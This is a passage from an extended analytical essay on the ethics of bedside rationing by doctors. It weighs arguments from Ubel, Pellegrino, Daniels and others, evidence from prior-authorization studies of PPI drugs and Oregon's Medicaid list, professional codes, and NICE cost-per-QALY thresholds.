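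Ubel's main reply is that no doctor follows Levinsky's rule. He guesses that even Levinsky does not order a thyroid test for every patient every few months, though he would if money were irrelevant. But constant testing produces false alarms, so a doctor could skip it for the patient's own good, which weakens the example. Pellegrino would also reply that a practice isn't right just because it is common. But he concedes that "marginally helpful tests, especially if they are expensive" are not justifiable. Skipping a slightly helpful test because of its cost to others is bedside rationing under Ubel and Goold's definition. So even Pellegrino, a firm defender of loyalty to the patient, seems to let cost count when the benefit is small enough.

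Another reply is that a doctor can be loyal to many patients at once. *Ethics of the fiduciary relationship between patient and physician* quotes Beauchamp and Childress's description of the doctor as a trustee for the patient's medical welfare, and notes that specific duties are hard to derive from such a broad idea. A trustee can owe fairness to several beneficiaries. The Physician Charter, which American and European internists' organizations drafted together, asks doctors to promote their patients' best interests and to ensure that resources are distributed fairly. According to *Who decides who goes first?*, a doctor who tried to do both in a shortage would have to weigh her relationship with all patients, including future ones, in the same way as her relationship with the current one.

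The argument depends on whom the doctor's promise was made to. If she made it to each patient separately, she may not trade one off against another, and the man in the emergency department has no claim on her, but she may make such trade-offs if the profession made the promise to patients in general. Pellegrino concedes that a society could change the promise, provided the profession announced the change. Patients do not seem to want their doctors to make these trade-offs. KFF Health News' *Consumers Don’t View Curbing Costs As Their Job When Choosing Treatments* describes focus groups with 211 people in Washington, D.C., and Santa Monica, California, most of whom did not want their doctors to factor costs into medical decisions. They might answer differently if someone asked them as taxpayers or premium payers, before they were ill.

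### Trust

The trust argument holds that patients who suspect that their doctor is saving money on them may hide symptoms or risky behavior, which would lead to worse care. Ubel and Arnold replied in 1995, according to Witlen, that there was little evidence of such harm.

Kao, Green and Zaslavsky (1998) found some evidence of lower trust outside traditional insurance, which pays doctors a fee for each service. They asked 2,086 patients of a large American insurer by telephone whether they trusted their doctors to put their health above keeping down the plan's costs. Among those with traditional insurance, 94% completely or mostly did. The share was 85% in managed care plans that also paid a fee for each service, 83% where doctors received a fixed sum per patient (capitation) and 77% where they received a salary. The differences suggest that payment affects trust, but people in different plans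 may differ in other ways. Oddly, salaried doctors were trusted least, although a plain salary gives a doctor less reason to withhold care than capitation does.

*Patient Trust is Not Harmed when HMOs Pay Doctors a Bonus* (2002), from Wake Forest University, reports an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing different people. A team led by Mark Hall, a law professor, asked 1,918 members of two health maintenance organizations (HMOs) questions about trust. HMOs are insurers that cover care mainly from their own network of doctors. The researchers then told a randomly chosen group how their plan paid their primary care doctor, including a bonus for meeting budget targets, and repeated the questions a month later. Compared with the control group, the disclosure raised average trust in doctors by 1.4% in the plan that used capitation and made no significant difference in the other plan.

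*How disclosing HMO physician incentives affects trust* (2002) reports that disclosure doubled the number of people with substantial knowledge of the incentives. But the researchers' disclosure pointed out more good features of the incentives than bad ones, and it described a payment scheme, which is much easier to accept than learning that your own doctor gave you the weaker drug. Managed Care's *Physician disclosure strengthens patients' trust* covers a later study with the same limitation, in which patients of two large physician groups in Boston and Los Angeles received letters about their doctors' pay.

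By contrast, *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship*, a review of many studies, links lower trust to managed care and the public disclosure of payments, and higher trust to patients not knowing how their doctor is paid. Kao, Zaslavsky and Green (2001) found that most patients did not know how their doctors were paid, and that most believed bonuses for reducing services would harm their care.

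This weakens Ubel and Arnold's reply. They were mainly defending rationing that patients do not know about, and patients cannot lose trust over something they have not noticed. If doctors kept the secret well, we would expect little evidence of damage, and its absence doesn't show how patients would react if they found out. Kao's 1998 survey and Hall's experiment didn't test the last step of the argument either, since both measured trust by questionnaire and not by what patients told their doctors. The prediction that rationing makes patients hide things is plausible, but these studies don't confirm it.

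Leaving limits to institutions may not protect trust either. In *Rationing cancer treatment*, clinicians describe telling patients about drugs that the public health service does not fund. One reports that patients often ask, "Can I trust you? I know I'm not getting the best treatment," even though the clinician did not make the funding decision.

### Unequal treatment

Daniel Sulmasy argued in 1992 that bedside rationing is "arbitrary and inherently inequitable". Two patients with the same condition may receive different care because their doctors weigh costs differently, which violates the principle that similar patients deserve similar treatment.

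Doctors differ in how much they ration at the bedside. De Ruijter and colleagues found more rationing among Dutch residents than among fully trained internists, and more at academic hospitals than elsewhere. Even a single clinician may be inconsistent. *How Physicians in Japan Consider Patients' Social Backgrounds* identifies three ways clinicians allocated limited resources: strict equality, pragmatic attention to context, and an approach the researchers call responsibility-sensitive. Clinicians often switched among these, sometimes within one case.

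Prejudice can turn such differences into discrimination. Rosoff discusses Mr. J, a 58-year-old Black man with kidney failure who has been mostly homeless for eight years. He cannot keep up a relationship with an outpatient dialysis center, so he gets most of his dialysis at the hospital, coming to the emergency department up to ten times a week in winter. His doctors consider this a waste of resources and want to stop dialysis and move him to hospice care, although he can decide for himself and wants to go on living. Rosoff wonders how they would view a rich white patient who behaved the same way. He points out that hospitals spend as much on people with advanced cancer to give them a few more months. The doctors may sincerely believe they are being good stewards, which makes the bias harder for them to notice.

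Ubel and Arnold reply that every way of allocating care can discriminate. Rationing by price, for instance, discriminates against people with less money. They want doctors to consider only medical costs and benefits, with careful oversight to catch those who consider anything else. Rosoff agrees that oversight would be necessary but expects it to be cumbersome, because a reviewer often cannot tell biased rationing from care properly tailored to the patient. A written rule is easier to review because critics can examine it once for everyone it covers, though Ubel argues that rules fail in other ways.

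Rosoff's best evidence for rules is the allocation of donor livers in the United States. Transplant doctors used to argue for the urgency of their own patients' cases, and there were large racial and ethnic disparities among the people who received livers. Subjective discrimination nearly disappeared after the transplant system adopted the MELD score, which ranks patients by a few blood measurements. But the doctors in this example had been pressing their own patients' cases as hard as they could, as Levinsky asks, rather than rationing at the bedside, so loyalty without a rule can be just as unfair as bedside rationing.

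### Time, training and judgment

Schafer also argued that most doctors have neither the time nor the expertise to weigh costs and benefits properly, so bedside rationing would be inefficient as well as unethical. Ubel and Arnold give the example of choosing between a test that detects 90% of cases of a disease and a much more expensive one that detects 91%. They think an informed doctor could reasonably order the cheaper test.

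The calculation is less simple than it sounds. Suppose the better test costs $100 more, and ignore false alarms. The cost of finding one additional case is the extra price divided by the share of patients who have the disease times the gain in detection:

$$\frac{\$100}{0.01 \times 0.01} = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

This assumes that 1% of patients have the disease. If 10% do, the cost falls to $100,000. A doctor who knows both prices and both detection rates could still be wrong by a factor of ten if she misjudges how common the disease is among her patients, and she would have to make many such estimates in a fifteen-minute appointment.

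Ubel and Arnold propose training doctors in advance, so that nobody has to work this out at the bedside. Economists could calculate the figures for common tests and drugs, and doctors would learn which ones offer little for their price. That would deal with most of the arithmetic, but it would not tell a doctor whether $1,000,000 is too much to pay for finding one more case, which depends on how bad the disease is and what else people want to spend money on. The ethicist Robert Veatch long argued that medical expertise gives doctors no special authority over value judgments, and Pellegrino saw no assurance that they are fairer than other people. Ubel and Arnold also advise caution, because society often pays large sums to treat people in extreme need even when cost-effectiveness figures look poor. If training included society's answer to such questions, doctors would mostly be applying a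 limit that others had set.

Doctors may not be alone in lacking competence, however. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* reports experiments in which both groups often made choices inconsistent with their own stated preferences. Many of the clinicians were nurses, so the results are not a direct test of doctors. Still, they suggest that moving the decision to a committee or a citizens' panel would not be enough to make it coherent, though a committee at least has time to check its work.

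### Where the savings go

In 1986 the philosopher Norman Daniels argued that American doctors have trouble justifying a refusal of care because the money they save need not help another patient. In a closed system, a fixed budget pays for everyone's care, so a doctor who refuses an expensive scan can say that the money will treat someone with a greater need. The United States has an open system, where money a doctor saves may become an insurer's profit or a shareholder's dividend, and she cannot direct it to a sicker patient. Daniels assumes that one patient's loss is justified only if someone with a stronger claim gains from it.

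Angell made the same point against enlisting doctors as "ad hoc rationers", and Rosoff considers it perhaps the most significant flaw in bedside rationing. If a transplant program doesn't offer a liver to one patient, another patient gets it, but if Mr. J's doctors stop his dialysis, nobody else gets more dialysis.

Savings may even hurt other patients. Brookings (2016) describes how American hospitals and doctors have financed free or subsidized care for uninsured people by charging insured people more. Aggressive cost control for the insured therefore leaves providers less able to treat those who cannot pay.

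Ubel and Arnold reply that money saved on health care does not have to go to health care. They argue that other social goals are just as important and also short of funds, so spending the money on schools, for example, could justify a patient's loss. This is reasonable, but it does not show that the money would go to schools. Ubel later accepted that savings should go toward "appropriate ends" and that the goal of health care should not be to maximize profits. Some savings presumably do reach the public through lower premiums or taxes, but neither the doctor nor the patient who went without the scan can tell how much.

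The objection also applies to institutions. An insurer that refuses to cover a drug for any of its members may keep the money just as easily as if a doctor had declined to prescribe it. Daniels's argument is therefore mainly a criticism of how the United States pays for care, and it is much weaker in a country with a fixed health budget. It doesn't apply to the ward doctor in the opening example, because if she gives up the intensive care bed, the man in the emergency department gets it. Anyone who thinks she acted wrongly needs a different reason, such as her loyalty to the woman she was treating.

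## The case for rationing by the treating doctor

Peter Ubel grants that bedside rationing can be haphazard or discriminatory and may reduce trust in doctors. He defends it anyway, as people defend democracy, because he thinks every other way of limiting care is worse. In *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, he assumes that health systems must withhold some useful care. Relying on prices alone would favor wealthy patients, and relying on rules alone would require endless exceptions, cost money to run and tempt doctors to get around the rules. He concludes that doctors must set some of the limits themselves, but he would keep many institutional limits and a small role for prices.

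According to Witlen, Ubel and Robert Arnold argued in 1995 that complex rules also endanger patients whose conditions the rules do not adequately account for.

### One drug and the ways to limit it

Ubel's main example is a patient he calls Ms. Johnson, who has acid reflux. Her doctor prescribes cimetidine, an H2 blocker. He knows that omeprazole, a proton pump inhibitor (PPI), would relieve her symptoms better, but he thinks it costs too much as a first treatment. Ubel asks how a health plan could reduce its use of PPIs if all its doctors had vowed never to ration. Without any controls, those doctors would almost never prescribe the cheaper drug.

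The plan could require every patient to try an H2 blocker first. It would need records of who had already tried one, including under a previous insurer, and an appeals process for patients who cannot take H2 blockers. It would also need an exception for people infected with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that doctors treat partly with PPIs. It might add another for severe reflux, but someone would have to define "severe". The cost of running all this would reduce whatever the plan saved on drugs.

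An institution could instead drop the definitions and have a gastroenterologist approve each PPI prescription. Two clinicians can judge severity better by discussing the patient than by using a form. But this scheme collapsed at one of Ubel's institutions when the specialists got tired of the calls. He expects similar trouble if radiologists must approve every scan. Such a system would also miss cheap tests whose total cost is high because doctors order them so often, such as x-rays for low back pain.

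Two other methods leave the prescription to the doctor. The plan can send doctors regular reports comparing their use of expensive services with their colleagues', which works because doctors hate being outliers. Or it can use capitation and make them bear part of the cost of what they order. Ubel argues that both methods save money only by encouraging bedside rationing. A doctor who cared only about her patients' interests would ignore the report, or wonder whether she was ordering too few scans.

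That inference overlooks the possibility that a doctor who earns a fee for each service orders tests that help nobody. If a report makes her notice, she can order fewer without depriving any patient of something useful. Some of Ubel's examples are similar. He says the back x-rays have almost no clinical value, and he calls it wasteful to send patients with new shoulder pain for MRI scans without asking a radiologist. Even Levinsky could accept giving those up. The reflux drugs are a better example of rationing because, on Ubel's account, the expensive one was better.

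Ubel proposes a guideline under which doctors try H2 blockers first whenever possible and decide on exceptions themselves. This needs no appeals office, but it works only if doctors sometimes choose the second-best drug without being forced to.

### Whether rules cost more than they save

Health plans have since tried the first of these methods on the same drugs. *Clinical and Financial Outcomes Associated With a Proton Pump Inhibitor Prior-Authorization Program* (2005) covers a state program with more than 1.2 million members in Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. In February 2002, the program began requiring approval for PPIs, and patients with milder conditions first had to try an H2 blocker for two weeks. Over the next year, spending on both kinds of drug fell from $50.1 million to $26.7 million, even after the program paid $20 in fees for each request.

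The exceptions caused trouble, as Ubel predicted, and the program revised its criteria after two months when doctors and patient advocates complained. But the rule did not become unmanageable. Patients who went without a PPI did not use more medical services over the following six months, though the researchers could not measure patients' symptoms or the time doctors spent on requests.

The rule saved money mostly because people did not request approval, either because the paperwork put them off or because they did not think it worth doing. The program approved 95.1% of the requests it received. But nobody made a request for about half of the patients who tried to fill a PPI prescription, and 43.5% of those patients got no acid-reducing drug through Medicaid, though some may have bought one themselves. The person who decided not to make a request must often have been the doctor. A doctor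 who skips the form for a patient who would have qualified is doing something close to bedside rationing, except that she may be saving her own time.

*Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) tested approval rules across many drugs. It studied low-income members of Medicare's drug program, many of whom the government had randomly assigned to plans with different rules. Requiring approval cut the use of a drug by 26.9%. Half of the people who went without the drug took a related one, and the other half took nothing. The rules saved about $96 per person a year and cost about $10 in paperwork.

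In a simulation that extended the approval rules to every unrestricted drug, though, the added paperwork cost more than the rules saved. This supports a narrower version of Ubel's premise. Approval rules suit expensive drugs that few people need, but no plan could afford to apply them to every cheap prescription, and presumably the same goes for x-rays and follow-up visits. It is less clear whether the existing rules are worth having. Brot and colleagues could not tell whether the rules harmed anyone's health, and their main estimates of the lost drugs' value to patients ranged from $56 to $207 per person a year.

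The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), which campaigns against prior authorization, estimates that the time doctors and their teams spend on it costs up to $32.7 billion a year. This figure leaves out what the rules save, so it does not show that they lose money. Most of the cost is labor, so software that fills in and checks forms could weaken Ubel's argument considerably. The software could also make it easier to find the wording that gets a request approved.

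The worry that rules affect the wrong patients has better support. The American College of Physicians' *Restricting PPI prescription refills reduced use without noticeable clinical effects* (2024) describes a Veterans Affairs program that limited refills for patients without a documented long-term need. Prescriptions fell by nearly 30%, with little sign of benefit or harm. But use also fell among patients for whom a PPI was appropriate to protect the stomach, which is the kind of mistake Ubel and Arnold had in mind.

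### Oregon and the problem of gaming

Ubel's main evidence of gaming comes from Oregon, where the Medicaid program made a ranked list of several hundred conditions and their treatments. From 1994, the legislature drew a line across it according to the budget, and the program paid only for treatments above the line. The state hoped to use the savings to insure more poor people. Ubel wrote that the plan "has not saved a dime" because doctors found ways around it. For example, when a patient had a condition below the line, doctors looked for additional diagnoses that would get the treatment covered.

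The program paid for all diagnostic visits, and some doctors exploited this by using the visits to provide treatments it did not cover. But this gaming explains only part of the result, so Ubel's claim is slightly too strong. State administrators estimated that the list saved 2% of spending in its first five years. It could not have saved much more even if every doctor had followed it, because it excluded few services, most of them of little medical value. In 1999 it covered 574 of 743 conditions. Oregon did reduce the share of residents without insurance from 17% in 1992 to 11% in 1997, but it paid for this mainly with a cigarette tax and by moving Medicaid members into managed care.

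The line later stopped being a way to ration. In 2012 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid barred the state from moving it if that would reduce benefits, and it has not moved since, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update*. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) also says that from January 1, 2027, the state may no longer refuse care because of a service's rank.

Oregon's experience suggests that politicians find it hard to cut useful care in public, while doctors can set limits that no legislature would vote for. This may be a better argument for Ubel's conclusion than gaming is. Critics see it as a defect, and *The bedside rationing paradigm and the shortcomings of modernist ethics* (2017) lists "the crumbling of political practice" among the side effects of defending bedside rationing.

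A more recent Oregon rule allows another check on gaming. In 2016 the program stopped paying for more than eight weeks of PPIs for ordinary reflux, partly because of doubts about their long-term safety, so the rule was not purely rationing. If doctors had changed patients' diagnoses to get around it, the share of new claims with a covered diagnosis should have risen. Smith and Herink (2017), in *Policy Evaluation*, found that it fell from 33% to 20%, while overall use halved. But the share with no relevant diagnosis on file rose from 57% to 77%, so the records do not rule out gaming. The records do show many people giving up, since doctors asked for approval within two weeks after only 176 of 644 refused claims. The program granted 174 of those requests.

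Gaming is also an odd reason to give doctors the decision. A doctor who exaggerates a diagnosis to get her patient a PPI is putting that patient first, and she would ignore a request to ration just as readily. If she can learn to give some patients the weaker drug for society's sake, she can also learn to report diagnoses honestly and let a rule apply. Both approaches require doctors to accept limits, so gaming doesn't settle who should set them. Ubel partly concedes this when he says that many rules would be less burdensome if doctors sometimes rationed. The least burdensome rules depend most on doctors' good faith. For example, North Carolina's Medicaid program let doctors write the qualifying reason for a PPI on the prescription, so the pharmacist could fill it without delay.

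American doctors had little reason to accept such limits, because their profession had taught them to do everything possible for each patient. Mantel, in *A Defense of Physicians’ Gatekeeping Role*, agrees with Ubel that the United States cannot control health costs without bedside rationing. She finds that malpractice law, informed consent and the duty of advocacy all favor the individual patient, and she would reform all three so that doctors could balance the patient's interests against society's. Until that happens, a doctor who obeys a limit may be blamed for the result. Much of the gaming may therefore reflect what doctors believed their job was, and doctors who had helped write a rule, or at least agreed to it, might behave differently. *Administrative Gatekeeping* (2009) looks for an alternative to both unrestricted advocacy and bedside rationing.

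### From tiny benefits to larger ones

Ubel meant his remark about thyroid tests to show that every doctor already forgoes some small benefit because of cost. Hurst and Danis give a better example, in which surgeons send patients home while a very small risk of a blood clot remains, although a longer stay would let staff watch for one. Few people would call this immoral. Hurst and Danis conclude that the question is which thresholds and processes are acceptable, rather than whether bedside rationing is ever acceptable.

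Some threshold is unavoidable, but a doctor who accepts a tiny loss has not agreed to a larger one. Ubel and Arnold limited their case to "marginally beneficial" services and admitted that these are hard to identify.

A benefit can also be tiny for each patient and large in total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that yearly eye exams for people with mild diabetes prevent one more case of blindness per 10,000 patients than exams every two years. Each patient who switches to the longer interval takes on a 0.01% higher risk of blindness, which many might accept in return for lower premiums. If two million patients switch, 200 more go blind. Switching may still be the right policy, but those 200 people lose far more than the word "marginal" suggests, because it describes only the added risk to each patient.

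Ms. Johnson's case is also unusually easy because she can come back in two weeks and get omeprazole if cimetidine doesn't work. A patient whose doctor skips a scan that would have found an early tumor may not get a second chance. The reflux example therefore supports rationing when the loss is small or reversible, but the loss in the ward doctor's case is neither. If the doctor gives up the intensive care bed, the chance of survival for her patient with pneumonia falls by 15 percentage points. She can defend that only by pointing to the man's larger gain of 35 points.

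### Six conditions for rationing fairly

To make bedside rationing fair, Hurst and Danis adapted a set of conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin had written for institutions and arrived at six:

1. Reciprocity: the patient gives something up within a closed group, such as the members of a health plan, whose other members would make the same sacrifice for her.
2. Justice: the doctor understands the main theories of fair distribution and reasons with them.
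3. Individual variation: she considers how this patient differs from the average one.
4. Consistency: she applies the same process in every case.
5. Explicitness: patients, doctors and those who pay for care can all examine the process.
6. Review: doctors regularly re-examine the process and the way they have used it.

Hurst and Danis ask doctors to consider who would benefit most and who is worst off, and then choose "the smallest available wrong", without having to pick one theory of justice. A patient who is much worse off should get the resource even if another would gain slightly more, but a patient who is only slightly worse off should not get it if another would gain much more. The choice between the two patients who need the intensive care bed is simple by this method, because the man is worse off and would also gain more.

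Consistency is harder when a doctor has to imagine the competing patient. To decide whether a scan is worth its cost, she has to picture someone else who might need the money. If she always pictures a person her own age, she will tend to give older or younger patients less than their fair share, so Hurst and Danis want doctors to ask themselves whom they are picturing.

Ordinary practice fails some of these conditions badly. If a doctor gives Ms. Johnson cimetidine and tells nobody why, nobody can review the decision, and the Danish and Dutch surveys suggest that such silence is common. The undisclosed rationing that Ubel and Arnold mostly defended could meet the explicitness condition only if the general policy were public. In Ethiopia, most of the doctors surveyed had no guideline for admission to intensive care, so consistency depended on each doctor's habits. In the United States, reciprocity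 often fails. Members of one insurance plan may count as a closed group, but it would be unfair to ask an uninsured patient to give up care for those members' benefit. Universal coverage makes reciprocity easier but doesn't guarantee it, because doctors can still discriminate against a minority.

Some intensive care units keep a log of the patients they turn away and the reasons. Hurst and Danis suggest similar logs for postponed operations in surgical departments and for drugs outside the formulary in hospital pharmacies. Doctors could then compare their decisions with their colleagues', without treating the average as the right answer. Nobody could log every decision, so logging would start with a few kinds, such as admission to intensive care or dialysis.

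All this takes time, and so does teaching doctors theories of justice. Ubel preferred bedside rationing mainly because it avoids bureaucracy, but fair bedside rationing needs some bureaucracy too. This would probably still be lighter than an approval system, because patients do not have to wait while someone reads the log.

### What professional codes ask of doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, used to reject bedside rationing. In an opinion issued in 1981 and updated in 1994 (reprinted in AMA, 2011), it said that the treating doctor must remain an advocate and "therefore should not make allocation decisions".

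The AMA adopted an opinion on stewardship in 2012. Some objected that it could wrongly limit doctors' ability to advocate for their patients (O'Reilly, 2012). The current version, *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022), makes the well-being of individual patients a doctor's "primary ethical obligation". It also requires doctors to be "prudent stewards" of society's shared resources and calls the two duties compatible.

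They are compatible mainly because the opinion requires so little stewardship. Doctors should choose the option that uses fewer resources when the alternatives offer "similar likelihood and degree of anticipated benefit". If "similar" means equal, this only rules out waste, and Levinsky could accept it. If "similar" also covers a slightly less sensitive test, the opinion permits a little bedside rationing. It can hardly cover Ms. Johnson's case, since she had a significantly better chance of relief with the expensive drug. Yet under the opinion, doctors should also disclose when resource constraints affect their decisions, which implies that constraints sometimes will.

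Other documents, such as the Physician Charter, combine the same two duties. Gratton and Keatings (2001), in *Advocacy and Rationing Are Compatible*, dispute Ubel's view of advocacy but agree that doctors should ration at the bedside. None of this helps the ward doctor much, because she cannot both get her patient the bed and leave it for the man. If her duty to her own patient is primary, stewardship can only decide between options that are equally good for that patient; otherwise, the codes need to explain when stewardship outweighs that duty. The AMA comes closest to explaining this in its pandemic guidance, which calls responsibility to the patient "paramount" but says the welfare of the wider population counterbalances it.

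The wording probably made the change easier to accept. In Sheeler's experiment, far more doctors accepted "stewardship" than a responsibility "to ration". Ubel (2015) argued in *Why It's Not Time for Health Care Rationing* that the debate had faded because people now talked about "parsimony" and "value", although the need to ration was as great as ever. He had once defended the word "rationing", but by then thought new words could sometimes improve the debate.

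The AMA now asks doctors to help develop fair policies for allocating scarce beds, organs and ventilators, while admitting that such policies can "impede" their duty to their own patients. Its opinion on *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* no longer contains the ban on allocation by treating doctors. Priority should go first to patients whom treatment would save from premature death or an extremely poor outcome, and anyone who is refused should get an explanation. The policies may not consider social worth, "perceived obstacles to treatment" or "past use of resources". Under such a policy, Mr. J's doctors could not use his failure to keep a place at an outpatient center, or too many visits to the emergency department, as a reason to stop his dialysis.

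## Leaving limits to institutions

Doctors who want institutions to limit care still have to respond when a limit affects their own patient. What they may do depends on how the health system divides three tasks that people debating bedside rationing often treat as one: setting the criteria for who gets care, applying them to a particular patient, and arguing that patient's case.

In the example of the last intensive care bed, hospital managers might decide that the bed goes to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most. An intensive care doctor would apply that criterion to both patients. The ward doctor would argue for the woman with pneumonia by reporting every true fact in her favor. The woman would probably not get the bed, because the man would gain more from it, but her own doctor would not have given it up on her behalf.

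In ordinary practice, the treating doctor often does all three. A doctor who decides alone that a scan isn't worth its price has set a criterion, judged that her patient doesn't meet it, and in effect denied an appeal, though no one has made one.

### Who should set the criteria

In *Who decides who goes first?*, the bioethicists Davide Battisti and Chiara Mannelli reject letting the treating doctor, a team of doctors or a team of experts set the criteria. Their premise is that everyone in a national health service has an equal claim to care, including the people who will go without it. Any difference in treatment therefore needs public and impartial reasons that everyone could accept, and the system must treat like cases alike.

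Battisti and Mannelli argue that the treating doctor should not set rationing criteria, partly because her decisions may be inconsistent and biased, as Sulmasy and Rosoff feared, and partly because nobody examines the values behind them. Those who would leave the criteria to her reply that only she knows her patient's condition. Battisti and Mannelli answer that this knowledge is essential for applying criteria but irrelevant to setting them. Knowing how badly a patient's lungs are failing, for example, does not help anyone decide whether younger patients should come first.

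A team of doctors would be more consistent than individual doctors and could publish its criteria, as Italian intensive care doctors did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But the public also needs to know the reasons for the criteria, and doctors generally lack some of the expertise needed to give them. Adding ethicists, lawyers, economists and patient advocates would help. An ethicist could show which answers have a coherent justification, but would not know better than anyone else which one is right. Battisti and Mannelli think that no team of experts has the authority to choose among the justified answers.

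They would give that choice to a political representative, advised by experts who do not vote. Their main argument is democratic. Most people accept science as a way to settle disagreements about facts, but no such method exists for disagreements about values, so people who regard each other as equals have to rely on majority rule. Referendums would be a poor way to settle such complex questions, so citizens should leave them to someone they elect or someone appointed by elected politicians. There could be several representatives, such as three from the governing majority and two from the opposition.

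Battisti and Mannelli also argue from consistency. Governments divide money between health care and education because that choice depends on values, and so does the choice between patients. This argument is weaker than the first, because parliaments delegate many value-laden decisions to independent agencies. A government could consistently delegate the criteria for choosing between patients too, provided it could take the decision back.

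Critics might object that politicians don't know enough to make such detailed decisions. Battisti and Mannelli reply that people without medical training can understand the values at stake, and experts can explain the rest. If a politician leans towards something discriminatory or disastrous, they expect the expert advisers to keep the decision lawful, well reasoned and workable, and democratic institutions to correct it if necessary. But advisers without a vote cannot block a bad decision, so protection would have to come from courts and parliaments. Neither reply addresses the opposite danger, illustrated by Oregon, that politicians who must set limits in public will set very few.

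Battisti and Mannelli concede that no criteria can cover every case, so the treating doctor will sometimes have to make an allocation decision herself. They want to keep this discretion as small as possible. They also welcome doctors' help in setting criteria, as long as the doctors do it in a different role, such as policy maker.

England has moved partway toward this proposal. Its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) measures a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most that the health service will normally pay for one QALY. Since March 2026, ministers have had the power to set this threshold, while NICE still controls its other methods. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes the threshold as "a matter of public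 policy" and therefore a decision for the elected government.

Many respondents to the government's consultation disagreed. Among those who commented on the scope of the new power, 40% raised concerns about political interference. Of all 203 respondents, 76% opposed freeing NICE from its duty to consult the public when ministers change the threshold. The government removed the duty anyway, arguing that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to ministers. Battisti and Mannelli might welcome the ministers' role, but they also want politicians to engage the public on such choices throughout their time in office. Dropping the duty to consult makes that less likely.

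### Accountability for reasonableness

Whoever sets the criteria, the people who lose by them need some reason to accept the result. Daniels and Sabin, whose conditions Hurst and Danis adapted for the bedside, proposed a fair process that they call accountability for reasonableness. They first developed it for managed care in the United States. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

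- **Publicity**: the institution publishes its decisions and the reasons for them. If it refuses a drug because of the price, it has to say so.
- **Relevance**: the decision rests on reasons that fair-minded people would agree are relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources. Fair-minded people are those who look for terms that others can also accept.
- **Revision and appeal**: the people affected can challenge a decision, and the institution revises it when new evidence or arguments justify a change.
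- **Enforcement**: someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

Daniels (2000), in an earlier article with the same title, explains why he prefers a process to a set of principles. Some countries had appointed national commissions to write principles for setting priorities, but a critic found those principles too general to use. People reasonably disagree about, for example, how much priority the worst-off should get or whether small benefits to many people can outweigh large benefits to a few. They may still accept a decision as fair if they can see the reasons and contest them. Daniels would let institutions work out their reasons as cases arise, without stating all their principles in advance, but he requires them to make those reasons public.

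One member of the public on the committee may not be enough. Daniels cites a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the only lay member of a cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee.

Most criticism concerns the relevance condition, because it is hard to tell which reasons pass. Battisti and Mannelli propose that reasons must at least be logical, impartial, consistent with the evidence and open to public discussion. This standard excludes favoritism and quackery, but arguments for treating the young first and for holding a lottery could both meet it.

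In *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Badano (2017) argues that nearly any criterion has some bearing on value for money, so institutions end up with long lists of criteria. Besides cost-effectiveness, NICE has considered disease severity, innovation, the end of life, disadvantaged groups and children. The framework does not rank these criteria, so when two conflict, the committee has to rely on intuition. Habit or lobbying by drug companies can then determine the outcome without anyone noticing, even though the committee has published its reasons. Badano also objects that the framework lets institutions give cost-effectiveness so much weight that small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for one person.

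Badano is right that the relevance condition seldom identifies a single best decision. It is more useful for excluding reasons, especially if an institution writes down what it will not consider. For instance, when a doctor asks the English health service to fund a treatment for one exceptional patient, NHS England's *Individual funding requests for specialised services* bars officials from considering whether the treatment would help the patient work or care for dependents.

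### A threshold and its exception

Suppose that a new drug costs £600 more per patient than the standard one. In ordinary cases it adds 0.015 QALY, equal to about five and a half days in full health, and in severe cases it adds 0.03. The cost per QALY for ordinary and severe cases, in pounds, is then:

$$\frac{600}{0.015} = 40{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{600}{0.03} = 20{,}000$$

At a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, the drug is too expensive for ordinary cases but good value for severe ones. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have severe disease, giving the drug to everyone costs £600,000 and adds 16.5 QALYs, or about £36,000 per QALY. A uniform rule for all patients would exclude the drug, and the severe patients would lose 3 QALYs that would have cost only £60,000. If more than a third of patients had severe disease, the average cost would fall below £30,000 per QALY. A uniform rule would then cover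 the drug for everyone, including patients for whom it costs £40,000 per QALY. In both situations, a rule with an exception for severe disease does better.

NICE now uses a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises new medicines and some other technologies. The drug in the example would be too expensive for ordinary cases but good value for severe ones at either end of that range. For ultra-rare diseases, the threshold is £100,000 to £300,000. NICE recommends about 70 treatments a year and expects the new, higher standard range to add three to five. The drug industry's trade association estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Neither figure measures how much health other patients may lose if the money comes out of their care, and that possible loss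 worried some respondents to the government's consultation.

Institutions can write many exceptions into the rule. In NICE's *Types of recommendation*, an "optimised" recommendation covers a smaller group of patients than the drug's license allows, sometimes because the drug is cost-effective only for that group. Such recommendations made up 47% of NICE's positive decisions from 2015 to 2024, according to the Office of Health Economics' *An Analysis of NICE’s Optimised Decisions from 2015 to 2024*. In the last two of those years, they covered an average of 31% of the patients the drug was licensed for.

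A restriction may also require the manufacturer's cooperation. NICE approved cabotegravir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV infection, only for people who cannot use preventive pills effectively. In draft guidance in September 2026, NICE rejected another injection, lenacapavir, while acknowledging that it reduces the risk of HIV more than the pills do (Bone, 2026, *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*). According to *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP* (Collins, 2026), the manufacturer had not accepted a restriction like the one on cabotegravir.

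The committee that wrote the rule never meets the patient, so whoever assesses her still has to recognize that her case is severe. If the rule accounts for severity, her doctor only has to apply it. Otherwise, the doctor has to notice that the rule fits her badly and argue for an exception.

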